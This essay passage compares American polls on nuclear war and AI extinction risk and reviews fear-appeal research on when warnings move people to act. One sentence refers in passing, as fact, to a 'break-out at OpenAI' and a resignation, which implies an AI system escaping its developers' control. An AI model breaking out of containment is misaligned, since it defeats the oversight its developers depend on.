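Polls about nuclear war and AI ask such different questions that they can be used to support almost any comparison. In 1984 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich and his colleague John Doble described American opinion on nuclear weapons in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, using a new national survey and older polls. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults on AI in 2023. The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults a question about AI in April 2023 and repeated it with a smaller sample in 2025.

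| Year | What the pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Would an all-out atomic or hydrogen bomb war destroy mankind? | 27% agreed |
| 1984 | Would an all-out nuclear war completely destroy both superpowers, with no winner? | 89% agreed |
| 1984 | Is all-out nuclear war likely within ten years? | 38% said yes, and 50% of those under 30 |
| 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within ten years? | 9% said at least moderately likely |
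| 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 2025 | The same | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

The 43% figure for AI measures concern, while the 38% figure for nuclear war measures expectation, so the higher number doesn't show that Americans now fear AI more. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are. When Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was within ten years, the same period used in the 1984 survey, only 9% considered it at least moderately likely.

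That comparison is not fair either, because the 1984 question was about a war, which could leave survivors, and the 2023 question was about the death of everyone. People in 1984 had lived with nuclear weapons for four decades and had seen what two of them did to Japan. Many of the people polled about AI in 2023 had only just heard of the danger, so their answers may have depended more on how the question was worded. Modern pollsters also tend to use online panels, whereas earlier ones interviewed people in person or by telephone.

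The polls are better for tracking one fear over time. Between 1955 and 1984, the superpowers acquired tens of thousands of warheads, and Americans became far more pessimistic about what a war would do. YouGov's figures on AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although AI systems improved greatly. Both YouGov polls were taken before the break-out at OpenAI and Coxon's resignation.

### Whether fear makes people act

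Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and two colleagues at Yale gave students pamphlets about tetanus, some with alarming descriptions and pictures. The more frightening pamphlet made students more anxious and more favourable to vaccination, but no more likely to get the injection. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and a suggestion that they plan a time to go. About 28% of those students got the injection, compared with 3% of the others. In a further group that received the plan without any frightening message, nobody got the injection. Only about 30 students received each kind of instruction, but the results suggest that people need both a reason to worry and something definite to do.

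Larger reviews have found broadly similar results. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average person who received one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of those who did not. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, which is evidence against Steven Pinker's worry that constant warnings make people give up. But an earlier review, by Kim Witte and Mike Allen in 2000, found that strong fear tended to produce denial and avoidance when people felt unable to help themselves.

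Neither review answers the question for warnings of extinction, because a person can choose to get an injection but can do almost nothing alone about a nuclear war or a superintelligence. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on reactions to the threat of nuclear war and found that most people seldom thought about it and did nothing to prevent a war. Activists differed partly in believing that political action could work.

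The fallout campaign suited this psychology unusually well. Parents could mail a child's tooth to the researchers, and scientists could sign Pauling's petition for a ban that governments knew how to carry out. Freeze supporters could vote for local resolutions. People warned that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone have nothing comparable to do unless the warning comes with a specific demand, such as compulsory audits or a limit on training runs.
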